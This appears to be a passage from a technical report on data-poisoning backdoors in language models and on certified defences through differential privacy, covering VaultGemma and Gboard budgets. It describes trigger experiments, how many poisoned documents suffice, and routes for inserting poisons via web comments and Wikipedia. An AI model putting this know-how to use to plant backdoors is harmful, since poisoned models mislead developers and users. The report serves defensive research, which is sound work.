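A reader commenting on the researchers' post suggested an explanation. A general attitude affects a model's answers to many kinds of questions, so ordinary training data pulls it back towards normal. A backdoor depends on a rare trigger that the clean data does not contain, so that data has little effect on what the model does when the trigger appears. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It measures how much poisoning worsens a language model's predictions on clean text, a general effect with no trigger, and finds that the damage grows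 with the percentage of poisoned data.

Clean data can even make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever the user mentioned the name Michael. The poisoned examples had no effect on their own. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples without the name, the model answered in German in 72% of cases where the name appeared. Their explanation is that all the poisoned examples contained both the name and the same kind of task, so either could predict a German answer. The clean examples contained the task without the name, so only the name remained a reliable predictor.

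The number of poisoned examples still mattered in these experiments. In a variant meant to give the model a 19th-century persona, training on 600 poisoned and 20,000 clean examples produced the persona in 77.3% of responses to prompts with the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total number of examples, the rate was 7.7%.

The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* holds that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a dataset of N examples can tolerate a number of poisons proportional to N/n, and no more. A dataset ten times as large could then tolerate ten times as many. But this is a limit on what any training method could achieve, and an ordinary method may fail with far fewer poisons. The conjecture is therefore compatible with 250 documents being enough at every size that Souly and colleagues tested.

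The privacy bound depends on k, the number of poisoned examples, so this count is what matters whether an attack needs a constant number or more as the dataset grows. At a given ε, adding clean data does not strengthen the bound.

With a constant count, the certified radius needed to rule out attacks stays in the hundreds of documents as the training set grows. If attacks always needed 0.1% of the data, the required radius would grow with the training set, and would be about 155,000 documents for the 13-billion-parameter model. A cautious defender would still want a larger radius than the constant count requires, because someone who can insert 250 documents can often insert more.

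The published number of poisons is not always equal to k. Geiping and colleagues' attacker alters existing images, and under the add-or-remove definition each alteration counts as one removal and one addition, so their 500 poisons amount to 1,000 changes. For language models, k is measured in whatever unit the training procedure clips, which may be a fixed-length stretch of text. A poisoned document that runs across two stretches would then count twice.

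### Getting the poisons into the data

An outsider can poison pretraining data from the web in several ways. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Nicholas Carlini and others that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used pretraining dataset, which is roughly 1,700 times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Carlini and others also described buying web addresses listed in datasets that distribute links instead of files.

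Graf and colleagues examined poisoning through comments posted on other people's web pages, which requires no control over any website. They simulated the attack on stored copies of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. About 3.4% of the pages had a comment section. Of the comments inserted there, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality pages. Multiplying these three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data.

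At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisons. Graf and colleagues estimate a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, to allow for a lower chance of success, and consider this feasible with automated posting. They also found that text in online advertisements does not reach the training data, because it is missing from the plain text that crawlers extract.

The comparison with 250 documents favors the attacker in two ways. First, the simulated comments averaged about 38 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and no one has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Second, some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written in ordinary prose.

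Fine-tuning data is harder for strangers to reach, but the attacker needs fewer examples. Wan and colleagues note that developers collect this data from users and from collections that anyone can contribute to. Souly and colleagues add that a malicious contractor could supply poisoned examples, though they say researchers have studied how practical this is less closely.

### The counts side by side

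The attacks below used from three poisoned images to half a million poisoned documents. Most of those that succeeded at least half the time used between 17 and 640 poisoned examples.

| Setting | Dataset size | Poisons | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text model, one chosen image | 3 million images | 3 | 40% success | Carlini and Terzis |
| Image-text model, one chosen image | 15 million images | 15 | 20% success | Carlini and Terzis |
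| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compliance with harmful requests | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | about 17 to 20 | 50% success (fitted curve) | Souly and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo, switch to German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 | over 80% success | Souly and colleagues |
| Instruction tuning of T5, positive label for a chosen name | about 5,000 examples | 100 | consistent effect on unseen tasks | Wan and colleagues |
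| Pretraining, gibberish after a trigger | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 250 | success at every model size; 100 failed | Souly and colleagues |
| Image-text model, backdoor | 3 million images | 300 | 50% success | Carlini and Terzis |
| Image classifier, one chosen image | 50,000 images | 500 | 90% success | Geiping and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning, 19th-century persona | 20,600 examples | 600 | 77.3% of responses | Clarke and colleagues |
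| Image classifier, one chosen image | 1.28 million images | about 640 | 80% success | Geiping and colleagues |
| Pretraining of an agent, malicious command, rare trigger | 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts | Hu and colleagues |
| Pretraining of an agent, malicious command, rare trigger | 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 20.0% of prompts in 32 attempts | Hu and colleagues |

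## How much of the loss can tighter accounting recover?

Tighter accounting can roughly double the certified radius, which is still far short of 250 poisoned documents. In one published setup for image classifiers, a prediction with p = 0.99 has a radius of 25 if the developer describes the training run by a conventional (ε, δ) pair. A fuller description of the same noise raises the radius to 48. Beyond that, the radius depends on how many models the defender can train, and it grows very slowly as that number increases.

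### What a single pair leaves out

A single run of DP-SGD satisfies infinitely many privacy budgets (ε, δ), because accepting a larger δ allows a smaller ε. For example, a run with ε = 0.152 at δ = 10⁻⁵ can also have ε = 0.065 at δ = 0.002 and ε = 0 at δ = 0.019. Developers usually report only one of these pairs, with a very small δ.

Under each (ε, δ) pair, changing one example can raise the probability of an outcome from P to at most e^ε · P + δ. This limit is a straight line when plotted against P. The true limit for Gaussian noise is a curve, and each line touches it at only one point. For the pair with δ = 10⁻⁵, that point is at P = 0.07%.

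Group privacy applies the same line k times. To overturn a prediction with p = 0.99, the attacker must raise the combined probability of the other labels from 1% to 50%, and the line lies above the curve throughout that range. Each step of the proof therefore overestimates how much the attacker can raise that probability under the noise, and the excess accumulates.

The δ term causes a second loss by capping the radius even at p = 1. *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017) points out that describing Gaussian noise by one (ε, δ) pair, or a few, always leaves open the possibility of a complete privacy failure, which the noise itself may rule out. Gaussian noise can't make an impossible label possible, so the cap comes only from describing the noise by a pair.

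*Gaussian Differential Privacy* calls the underlying mistake "premature summarization". The remedy is to keep the full description of the noise throughout the calculation and reduce it to a single number only at the end.

*Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) compared two ways of calculating ε for a group of k examples. It used 2,000 steps of DP-SGD, with each example entering a batch with probability 1% and δ fixed at 10⁻⁶. With the generic group privacy formula, the group's ε grew exponentially with k. With a calculation specific to DP-SGD, it stayed close to k times the ε for one example, even when the group's ε reached about 50.

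The generic formula also caused a numerical problem. Keeping δ at 10⁻⁶ for a group requires a one-example guarantee with a much smaller δ, which can be too small to compute reliably. At σ = 1, Google's TensorFlow Privacy library returned an infinite ε for groups of nine or more, whereas Ganesh's method gave a finite value.

Even a finite ε can give a certificate too weak to be useful. With σ = 1 in this setting, a prediction with p = 0.99 has a radius of only about three under the best available accounting.

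### Three fuller descriptions of the noise

**Rényi DP** measures how far apart two distributions are with a formula that has an adjustable order, α > 1. If P and Q are the distributions of trained models on two neighbouring datasets, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α]

A procedure satisfies Rényi DP if the Rényi divergence of order α between its output distributions is at most ε(α) for every pair of neighbouring datasets. A larger α gives more weight to rare outcomes that one dataset makes much more likely than the other. The values of ε(α) for successive training steps add up. Liu and colleagues use the resulting limit, under which one change to the dataset can raise an outcome's probability from P to at most (e^(ε(α)) · P)^((α−1)/α). The defender may choose whichever α gives the tightest limit. The limit has no δ term, so an outcome with probability zero stays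 at zero.

**Gaussian DP** describes the privacy loss by comparison with two bell curves. Suppose someone sees the trained model and has to decide which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. Training satisfies Gaussian DP with parameter μ if this is at least as hard as deciding, from a single draw, whether a number came from a normal distribution centred at 0 or one centred at μ, both with standard deviation 1. One change can then raise a probability from P to at most

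Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* proves that the combined privacy loss of many small steps approaches this form, much as the sum of many small random effects approaches a bell curve. This makes μ a natural summary of a long training run.

**A privacy profile** is the complete list of pairs. For each ε, it gives the smallest δ for which the guarantee holds. If a procedure has exactly the privacy of two bell curves μ apart, its profile is

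δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

The three pairs in the earlier example are points on this profile for μ = 0.0477. Unlike μ, a profile can describe noise of any shape, including the mixtures that arise when poisoned examples enter only some batches.

Gaussian DP gives the simplest rule for groups. Each change adds μ inside the brackets, so k changes turn μ into kμ. The other labels together start at 1 − p, and they stay below one half as long as

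k < Φ⁻¹(p)/μ

This is equivalent to turning the clean dataset into the poisoned dataset one change at a time and using the best pair for each change, instead of the same pair for all of them.

### A worked example: 25 changes or 48

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* includes an experiment on CIFAR-10 with σ = 3, batches of 128 out of 50,000 images, and eight epochs. Each image therefore enters a batch with probability γ = 128/50,000, or 0.256%, and training takes 3,125 steps.

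When σ/γ is large, as it is here, each step behaves almost like a Gaussian mechanism with standard deviation σ/γ. One image moves the sum of the gradients by at most one clipping limit, and only when it is in the batch, so its average effect on a step is γ, against noise of σ. Over T steps, the effects combine like the sides of a right triangle, which gives

μ ≈ √T · γ/σ = 55.9 × 0.00256/3 ≈ 0.0477

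For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326. Dividing by 0.0477 gives 48.8, so the radius is 48. After 48 changes, the other labels have a probability of at most 48.5%. The group privacy formula with ε = 0.152 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives a limit of almost 1,500% for the same 48 changes.

The table compares the radii for several values of p. For each p, the Rényi column uses the α that minimises the Rényi limit, which gives the condition k < (√(2 ln(1/(1 − p))) − √(2 ln 2))/μ.

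| p | ε = 0.152, δ = 10⁻⁵ | Rényi DP | Gaussian DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 0.999 | 40 | 53 | 64 |
| 0.9999 | 52 | 65 | 77 |

Much of the improvement comes from dropping the convention that δ should be far below 1/n. That convention exists to protect people's records, and a certificate against poisoning doesn't need it. If the defender uses ε = 0.065 and δ = 0.002, ordinary group privacy already gives a radius of about 40 at p = 0.99. That pair is tight for outcomes with a probability of about 8%, in the middle of the range that the probability of the wrong labels has to cross.

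The radius also depends on the length of training. With 15 epochs instead of eight, μ rises to 0.065 and the radius at p = 0.99 falls from 48 to 35. All these radii count additions and removals, so a radius of 48 covers only 24 relabelled images.

### A claimed advance with an error in its proof

Liu and colleagues were the first to use a fuller description of the noise to certify individual predictions against poisoning. They reported that their method could certify against more than twice as many changes as earlier methods.

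For MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), they trained 1,000 copies of a small network on the whole dataset. For CIFAR-10, they trained 500 copies on subsets of 10,000 images. All batches had about 128 images. For each test image, they then counted how often each label occurred and computed a radius at 99.9% confidence.

On Fashion-MNIST, they reported that 52.21% of test images were classified correctly with a radius of at least 80 changes, which is the certified accuracy at 80. The best alternative they tested reached 27.23%. The median radius was 89 with Rényi DP, compared with 23 when they used (ε, δ) pairs to describe the same kind of training. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, the median radius was only 3 even with a larger network, and the largest was 17.

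These results depend on a new group privacy theorem for DP-SGD. An image enters a batch with probability q, so at least one of k poisoned images does so with probability

q′ = 1 − (1 − q)^k

The theorem takes the Rényi formula for one example, replaces q with q′ and leaves the noise unchanged. When k poisoned examples fall in the same batch, they can move the sum of the clipped gradients by k clipping limits, but the proof assumes that the sum changes by at most one clipping limit even when the datasets differ by k examples.

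The error is clearest when every batch contains the whole dataset. Then q = 1 and q′ = 1 for any k, so the theorem would give the same guarantee against a million poisoned examples as against one.

An appendix to *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* identifies the error and derives a corrected version. The corrected version keeps q′ but divides the noise by k, because the sum can move k times as far. This bound is valid but very pessimistic, since it treats every batch that contains any poisoned example as if it contained all of them.

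In the σ = 3 example with p = 0.99, the corrected bound gives a radius of only about 4. The invalid formula gives about 40, close to the 38 from a sound Rényi calculation.

The invalid formula comes so close because a small batch rarely contains more than one poisoned example. With 80 poisons among 60,000 images and batches of 128, a batch contains 0.171 poisons on average. About 15.7% of batches contain at least one, and 1.3% contain two or more. The formula doesn't account for multiple poisons in a batch, so it understates the average shift by about 8%.

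The mistake therefore invalidates the proof behind the reported radii, but they may not have been far too large. With small batches, an exact calculation can recover most or all of the difference, partly because the Rényi method is somewhat loose. The error would matter much more with large batches, which private training often uses.

### Counting the poisons in each batch

An exact calculation has to account for every number of poisons a batch could contain, weighted by its probability. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) proposed this approach. If each of k examples enters a batch independently, the number in the batch follows a binomial distribution, and so does the largest possible shift in the sum, measured in clipping limits. The noisy sum then follows a mixture of bell curves, with one centred at 0 for batches without poisons, one at 1 for batches with a single poison,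 and so on. Ganesh did the full calculation for groups of up to k additions or up to k removals.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* turns the idea into a certificate against any combination of the two. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split the k changes into r₊ additions and r₋ removals. There are k + 1 ways to do this, from all removals to all additions, and the certificate has to hold for each.
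2. For each split, write down the worst pair of distributions for one training step. On the original data, the noisy sum is centred at i, where i is the number of removed examples that would have been in the batch. On the changed data, it is centred at −j, where j is the number of added examples in the batch. Both numbers are binomial, and the standard deviation is σ.
3. Combine all the training steps numerically. The privacy loss of a step is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of what happened in it. The losses of successive steps add up, so the software computes the distribution of their sum and rounds in the cautious direction.
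4. Convert the result into a privacy profile δ(ε) and compare the labels.

If the top label has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the prediction has a certificate when, for every split,

max e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

Each maximum is over all values of ε, including negative ones. The first term is the lowest probability that the top label can fall to. The second is the lowest possible probability that the output is not the runner-up. If the two terms add up to more than 1, the top label must still be ahead.

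Treating the splits separately helps because adding examples distorts the distribution differently from removing them. A single profile for all splits would have to combine the worst features of each, although no actual attack has all of them at once. The paper shows a visible gain for 100 changes at σ = 0.05. At σ = 3 the gain should be small, because the total average shift is kγ however the changes are divided.

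The method is tight in the sense that no proof using only p, the noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps can certify more. Ganesh gives a simple example that reaches this limit for additions. The model has one parameter, ordinary examples have no effect on it, and every poisoned example pushes it as far as clipping allows. At each step, the parameter moves by an amount that depends only on the number of poisons in the batch and the noise.

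Poisons in a real network are unlikely to all pull in exactly the same direction at full strength in every step. A proof that took the network and the data into account might therefore give a larger radius, but it would no longer apply to every model and every possible poison.

Guaranteeing privacy for only the final model might also recover some of the loss. The current calculation covers every intermediate version of the model, but a poisoning attack normally matters only through the final one. Researchers have proved stronger guarantees for the final model alone in convex problems, where training has no misleading local minima, but neural networks are not convex. *Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* states that for general non-convex training the standard accounting is already tight, even if the developer releases only the final model. Ganesh, a co-author, is more cautious in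 the later paper and conjectures that any improvement is marginal and may be zero.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST used ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network pretrained on ImageNet, so the guarantee covers poisons in the CIFAR-10 or MNIST data but not in ImageNet. For both datasets, the researchers set σ to 3 and the batch size to 128, and averaged each image's gradient over 50 altered copies to improve accuracy under noise.

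The paper reports higher certified accuracy than the analysis by Liu and colleagues. It also compares its results with partition voting, a defence that trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data. It plots certified accuracy as curves and gives no table of values, but the radius for a given p can be calculated from the training settings. For MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, eight epochs give μ ≈ 0.0435 and a radius of 53 at p = 0.99, slightly more than the 48 for CIFAR-10.

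These figures approximate each step as a single bell curve. Allowing for the binomial mixture lowers the CIFAR-10 radius from 48 to about 47, so for this kind of training, a defender can closely estimate the exact answer with one line of arithmetic.

### The cost of estimating p

As with the simpler certificates, the defender can use only the value of p that a sample of trained models supports. The table shows how the radius grows with the number of models, if they all agree, at μ = 0.0477 and 99.9% confidence.

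| Models trained | Supported p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.933 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 51 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 67 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 79 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 91 |

The first 1,000 models provide most of the certified radius, and each further tenfold increase adds less than the one before. Certifying against 100 changes would take about 7.5 million unanimous models, and certifying against 250 would take more than 10³³. Gaussian DP has no maximum radius in theory, but at this noise level no defender could demonstrate a radius near 250.

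A few disagreements among the models reduce the radius only slightly. If one model in 1,000 gives a different label, the supported p is 0.991 and the radius falls from 51 to 49.

The sampling limit probably explains why Liu and colleagues got the same largest radius, 147, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST when they counted labels. With the same number of models and the same privacy settings, every image that all 1,000 models label identically gets the same radius, however easy the image is.

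Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the models' confidence scores instead of counting labels. This uses more information from each model, because a score of 99.9% counts for more than a score of 60%. The largest radius on MNIST rose from 147 to 193, but the median fell from 127 to 94 because the models' uncertainty now reduced the radius for less clear-cut images. These numbers all depend on the faulty theorem, but they still illustrate the trade-off between counting labels and averaging scores.

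The defender must train each model in full, and Liu and colleagues expect this to limit direct use of their method to systems particularly sensitive to attack.

For large language models, the number of training runs is a more immediate obstacle than the accounting. Any majority certificate requires showing that p is above one half, which takes at least ten unanimous models at 99.9% confidence. Souly and colleagues trained three models for each combination of settings in their pretraining experiments. At the same confidence, three unanimous models show only that p is at least 10%.

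## What privacy budget would cover tens or hundreds of poisons?

To certify a prediction against 250 changed examples, a developer would need a privacy budget of about ε = 0.016 with δ = 0, or μ = 0.009 with Gaussian noise, even if 99% of training runs agree on the label. The budgets of well-documented private models are far larger. For such a prediction, the budgets of Google's keyboard models would cover one to three phones. The budget of VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained privately from scratch, would cover about 50 short stretches of text, or roughly 19 poisoned documents. More training data would raise these numbers, and reaching the hundreds is mathematically possible, but the required settings are hard to use.

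### The required budgets

Solving the earlier radius formulas for the budget gives ε < ln(50)/k and μ < 2.326/k for a prediction with p = 0.99. The table lists these upper limits for several attack sizes. The last column restates the μ limit as the ε that the same noise provides at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is the form that developers of private language models usually publish.

| Changes to cover (k) | ε, with δ = 0 | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for this μ |
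|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.13 |
| 250 | 0.016 | 0.0093 | 0.049 |
| 500 | 0.0078 | 0.0047 | 0.024 |

One example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 1.6% when ε is 0.016, but can multiply it by up to 7.4 when ε is 2.

The table counts additions and removals and assumes the defender has shown p to be at least 0.99, which takes about 690 unanimous training runs at 99.9% confidence. A more consistent model can use only slightly weaker privacy. Covering 250 changes requires ε = 0.025 or μ = 0.012 at p = 0.999, compared with ε = 0.006 or μ = 0.005 at p = 0.9.

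Limiting an attack's average success rate requires similar budgets. Suppose an attack succeeds by chance in 5% of training runs. To keep 250 poisons from raising that rate to 50%, ε must be below ln(10)/250, or about 0.009.

In the CIFAR-10 example, extending the radius from 48 to 250 with the same batches and number of epochs would require raising σ from 3 to about 15.

A developer who works backwards from a conventional (ε, δ) pair will add more noise than necessary, or stop training too early. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) considers a case with σ = 5, a 0.1% chance of each example entering a batch, and a target joint guarantee of ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁶ for any group of 16 examples. The generic group privacy formula allows fewer than 100 training steps, while a calculation made for the whole group allows more than 1,000.

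### VaultGemma: one change or about fifty

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model, as the largest open model pretrained entirely with differential privacy. A year later, *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still used it as the example of a privately pretrained model.

The *VaultGemma* technical report (Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Using only this pair, group privacy certifies a prediction with p = 0.99 against one changed sequence, and it cannot certify any prediction against more than 12, however consistent the model is.

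This pair greatly understates the protection against poisoning. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report training for 100,000 steps, with an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. They don't state the total number of sequences, but 13 trillion tokens would make about 12.7 billion. Each sequence would then have a probability γ of about 0.0041% of entering a given batch.

The shortcut from the CIFAR-10 example, μ ≈ √T · γ/σ, gives 0.021 for these settings and a radius of 110. However, the shortcut works only if σ is well above 1. With less noise than that, a sequence stands out more in the few batches that contain it. A better approximation is

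μ ≈ γ · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1))

At σ = 3, the two formulas differ by only 3%. At σ = 0.614, the second gives a μ of 0.047, more than twice the value from the first, and the radius falls to about 50. If the mixture had fewer sequences, each would enter more batches and the radius would be smaller, such as about 35 with 9 billion sequences.

Ordinary Gaussian noise with a μ of 0.047 would give an ε of about 0.26 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, far below the published 2. The difference comes from extremely rare noise values that would reveal in a single step that a sequence was in the batch. These values determine ε at such a small δ, but they hardly matter for a certificate in which the wrong labels start with a combined probability of 1%.

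The noise could support a radius of 50 if someone knew p. Demonstrating that p = 0.99 would take about 690 training runs, and the one actual run used 2,048 Google TPU chips.

### Keyboard models: one to three phones

Google's Gboard keyboard uses small language models to suggest the next word and rank possible corrections. Google trains them by federated learning on text from many users' phones. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), the first model with a formal privacy guarantee went into production in February 2022. That model predicted the next word for people typing in Spanish.

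*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports the privacy budgets of 20 later models, most of them in terms of zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), which has a single parameter, ρ. A procedure satisfies zCDP if the Rényi divergence of every order α is at most ρα. For Gaussian noise, μ = √(2ρ).

The 13 next-word models have ρ from 0.25 to 1.86, which corresponds to μ from 0.71 to 1.93. At p = 0.99, the strongest guarantee covers three phones and the weakest covers one. For the seven models that rank corrections, Xu and colleagues also give ε, which ranges from 5.13 to 9.56 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These ε values certify nothing at p = 0.99, while the corresponding μ values certify one or two phones.

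Xu and colleagues point out that the US Census Bureau used a looser privacy budget than any of theirs, with ρ above 2.6. A ρ of 2.6 would cover one change at p = 0.99.

The next table compares these models with two conventional limits on ε. The first, ε = 1, is the upper end of the range for simple published statistics, and the second, ε = 10, is the usual ceiling in deep learning. For these two rows, the last column assumes δ = 10⁻⁵ and Gaussian noise.

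| Budget | What counts as one change | Radius from (ε, δ), p = 0.99 | Radius from the noise itself, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statistics, ε = 1 | one example | 3 | 8 |
| Deep learning ceiling, ε = 10 | one example | 0 | 1 |
| VaultGemma, ε = 2 | one 1,024-token sequence | 1 | about 50 |
| Gboard, next word, ρ = 0.25 to 1.86 | one phone | 0 | 1 to 3 |
| Gboard, corrections, ε = 5.13 to 9.56 | one phone | 0 | 1 to 2 |

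Some researchers accept budgets above the usual ceiling. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with ε = 8 and ε = 16. At ε = 16, group privacy can certify a prediction against a single changed sequence only if fewer than about one in 18 million training runs would produce a different prediction.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer training system for Gboard that collects the data before training starts. Google can then have every phone take part equally often and space its contributions as far apart as possible. The resulting models are more accurate and have smaller budgets than those from the old system. But covering 250 phones would require a ρ of about 0.00004, almost 6,000 times smaller than the best value that Xu and colleagues reported.

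### How many changes does one poisoned document make?

The 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments can count as more than 250 changes or as only one, depending on the unit the privacy guarantee protects, since k is counted in that unit.

VaultGemma's privacy unit is a sequence of exactly 1,024 tokens. To fill each sequence, the training software splits long documents and packs short ones together. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so all 250 would fill at least 411 sequences. If each document starts at a random point in a sequence, it touches 2.64 sequences on average, for a total of about 660. At that rate, a radius of 50 sequences covers about 19 such documents.

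Repetition can raise the number further, because each copy of a document counts separately. VaultGemma's training mixture includes some documents up to seven times. If all 250 poisoned documents appeared seven times, they would make about 4,600 changes. For most of its data sources, the mixture includes each document fewer than three times.

Packing creates another problem for a poisoning guarantee, because VaultGemma's guarantee applies to packed sequences. If the software concatenates documents in order, inserting one document shifts all the text after it and may change every sequence from that point on. To limit poisoning, a developer would have to pack the data so that adding a document doesn't change the other sequences.

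Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model behaves essentially as if it had not been trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain relevant information, the model can generally provide it. The same applies to an attacker's message, so an attacker can get past a guarantee for single sequences by repeating the message across many of them.

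### A guarantee for each user

Under a user-level guarantee, 250 poisoned documents submitted by one account count as one change rather than 660. Sinha and McKenna recommend user-level guarantees where the data maps clearly to users, but say that protecting sequences was the natural choice for VaultGemma's mixture of web documents, code and scientific articles.

Web text has no reliable equivalent of a user. A developer could treat each website as one unit, which would limit an attacker who buys a single site. This approach would do little against comments posted on other people's websites, because 250 comments on 250 sites would still be 250 changes.

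Even when the guarantee counts each user account as one change, it is only as strong as the barriers to creating accounts. An attacker with 250 accounts can make 250 changes. For Gboard, each change requires a phone or something that passes for one. The smallest group of phones in Xu and colleagues' table, for Portuguese in Portugal, has about 830,000. An attacker with 250 of them would control only 0.03% of the group, but the guarantee for that model's next-word predictions covers only one phone.

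The attacker must also be unable to bypass the clipping. Xie and colleagues assume that a trusted server clips every user's update, so their certificates hold even if an attacker rewrites the software on a phone. In the system Xu and colleagues describe, the phone clips its own update, and they limit their privacy guarantee to "well-behaved clients". The guarantee covers someone who types poisoned text into an unmodified keyboard, but not someone who changes the app to send an oversized update.

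The new Gboard system should close this gap. Phones upload encrypted training data instead of model updates, and the private training runs inside protected hardware on Google's servers, using code that outsiders can inspect. Daly and colleagues designed the system for privacy and easier operation, but it also keeps phone owners from tampering with the clipping.

### Larger datasets help

The budgets above make the guarantee look hopeless, but a larger dataset gives each example less influence. Making E passes over N examples in batches of B takes EN/B steps, and each example enters a batch with probability B/N. Substituting these into the formula for μ gives, for σ well above 1,

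μ ≈ √(EB/N)/σ

With the other settings fixed, a dataset 100 times as large therefore has a certified radius ten times as large. If the number of poisons an attack needs stays nearly constant as datasets grow, the certified radius of a large enough dataset will cover that number.

For one training pass over 100 million examples with σ = 3, batches of 1,000 give a μ of 0.00105 and a radius of about 2,200 at p = 0.99, almost nine times the 250 needed. Batches of 500,000, close to VaultGemma's batch size, give a radius of 98. Accounting for how many poisons fall into each batch lowers the radii only slightly, to roughly 2,100 and 95.

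The radius of 2,200 is unrealistic for a language model. The noise in the average gradient is proportional to σ/B. With σ = 3 and batches of 1,000, this ratio is about 2,500 times as high as VaultGemma's. Sinha and McKenna predict a private model's performance by assuming that this ratio largely determines how well a model of a given size learns in a given number of steps.

Gboard's results support this assumption. On more than three language tasks, Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones and a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7, which keeps the ratio of multiplier to phones the same. The final accuracy was similar or slightly better with the larger rounds.

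Since γ/σ is the same as B/(Nσ), the radius can be written in terms of this ratio:

k < Φ⁻¹(p) · (N/√T) · (σ/B)

For a fixed number of steps and a fixed ratio of σ to batch size, the batch size cancels out and the radius is proportional to the number of examples. Larger batches still help when σ is small, because they let the developer raise σ without making the average gradient noisier. If VaultGemma's batches and noise multiplier were both five times as large, the radius would rise from about 50 sequences to about 108, but training would take five times as much computation. Increasing both further would add almost nothing, because the limit for this ratio is about 110.

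Covering the 660 sequences that 250 poisoned documents would touch therefore requires other changes. With batches that large, VaultGemma would need about six times as much training data, or about 77 trillion tokens. The extra data would have to be new text, because repeating sequences could also repeat the attacker's documents. With the existing data, it would need either six times as much noise in the average gradient or one thirty-sixth as many training steps.

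In federated learning, the number of users sets a similar limit. With a million phones and 6,500 in each round, a phone has to take part again after about 153 rounds on average, and each time adds to its influence. Xu and colleagues say strong guarantees are difficult to achieve when training runs for 3,000 rounds. The guarantee that covers three phones comes from a population of about 15 million phones, each taking part at most twice. The Portuguese model had 830,000 phones, each of which could take part up to eight times.

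## What happens to accuracy at those budgets?

At ε = 8, private training reduces accuracy only a little for models pretrained on public data, but a lot for models trained from scratch. Most published benchmarks test nothing below ε = 1, which is far above the budgets needed to cover 250 poisons. In the most detailed experiments below ε = 1, accuracy eventually fell so far that more privacy weakened the certificates. The largest attacks certified in those experiments involved about five malicious users or 12 poisoned images.

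### Signal and noise in a training step

DP-SGD adds independent noise with standard deviation σC/B to the gradient for each parameter, where σ is the noise multiplier, C the clipping limit and B the batch size. In a model with d parameters, the noise vector therefore has a length of about √d · σC/B. The average of the clipped gradients can't be longer than C, however many parameters the model has, and is usually much shorter because the gradients of different examples partly cancel out.

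ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. In the CIFAR-10 example with σ = 3 and batches of 128, the noise vector is almost 80 times as long as the longest possible signal. VaultGemma has about 90 times as many parameters, but its batches hold about 518,000 sequences and its σ is 0.614, so its noise vector is about 4% as long as the longest possible signal.

A model can still learn when the noise is much longer than the signal, because most of the noise points in directions that hardly affect the loss. If g is the average gradient and the optimiser takes a small step of size η, the expected change in the loss is approximately

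−η‖g‖² + ½η² · [gᵀHg + (σC/B)² · tr(H)]

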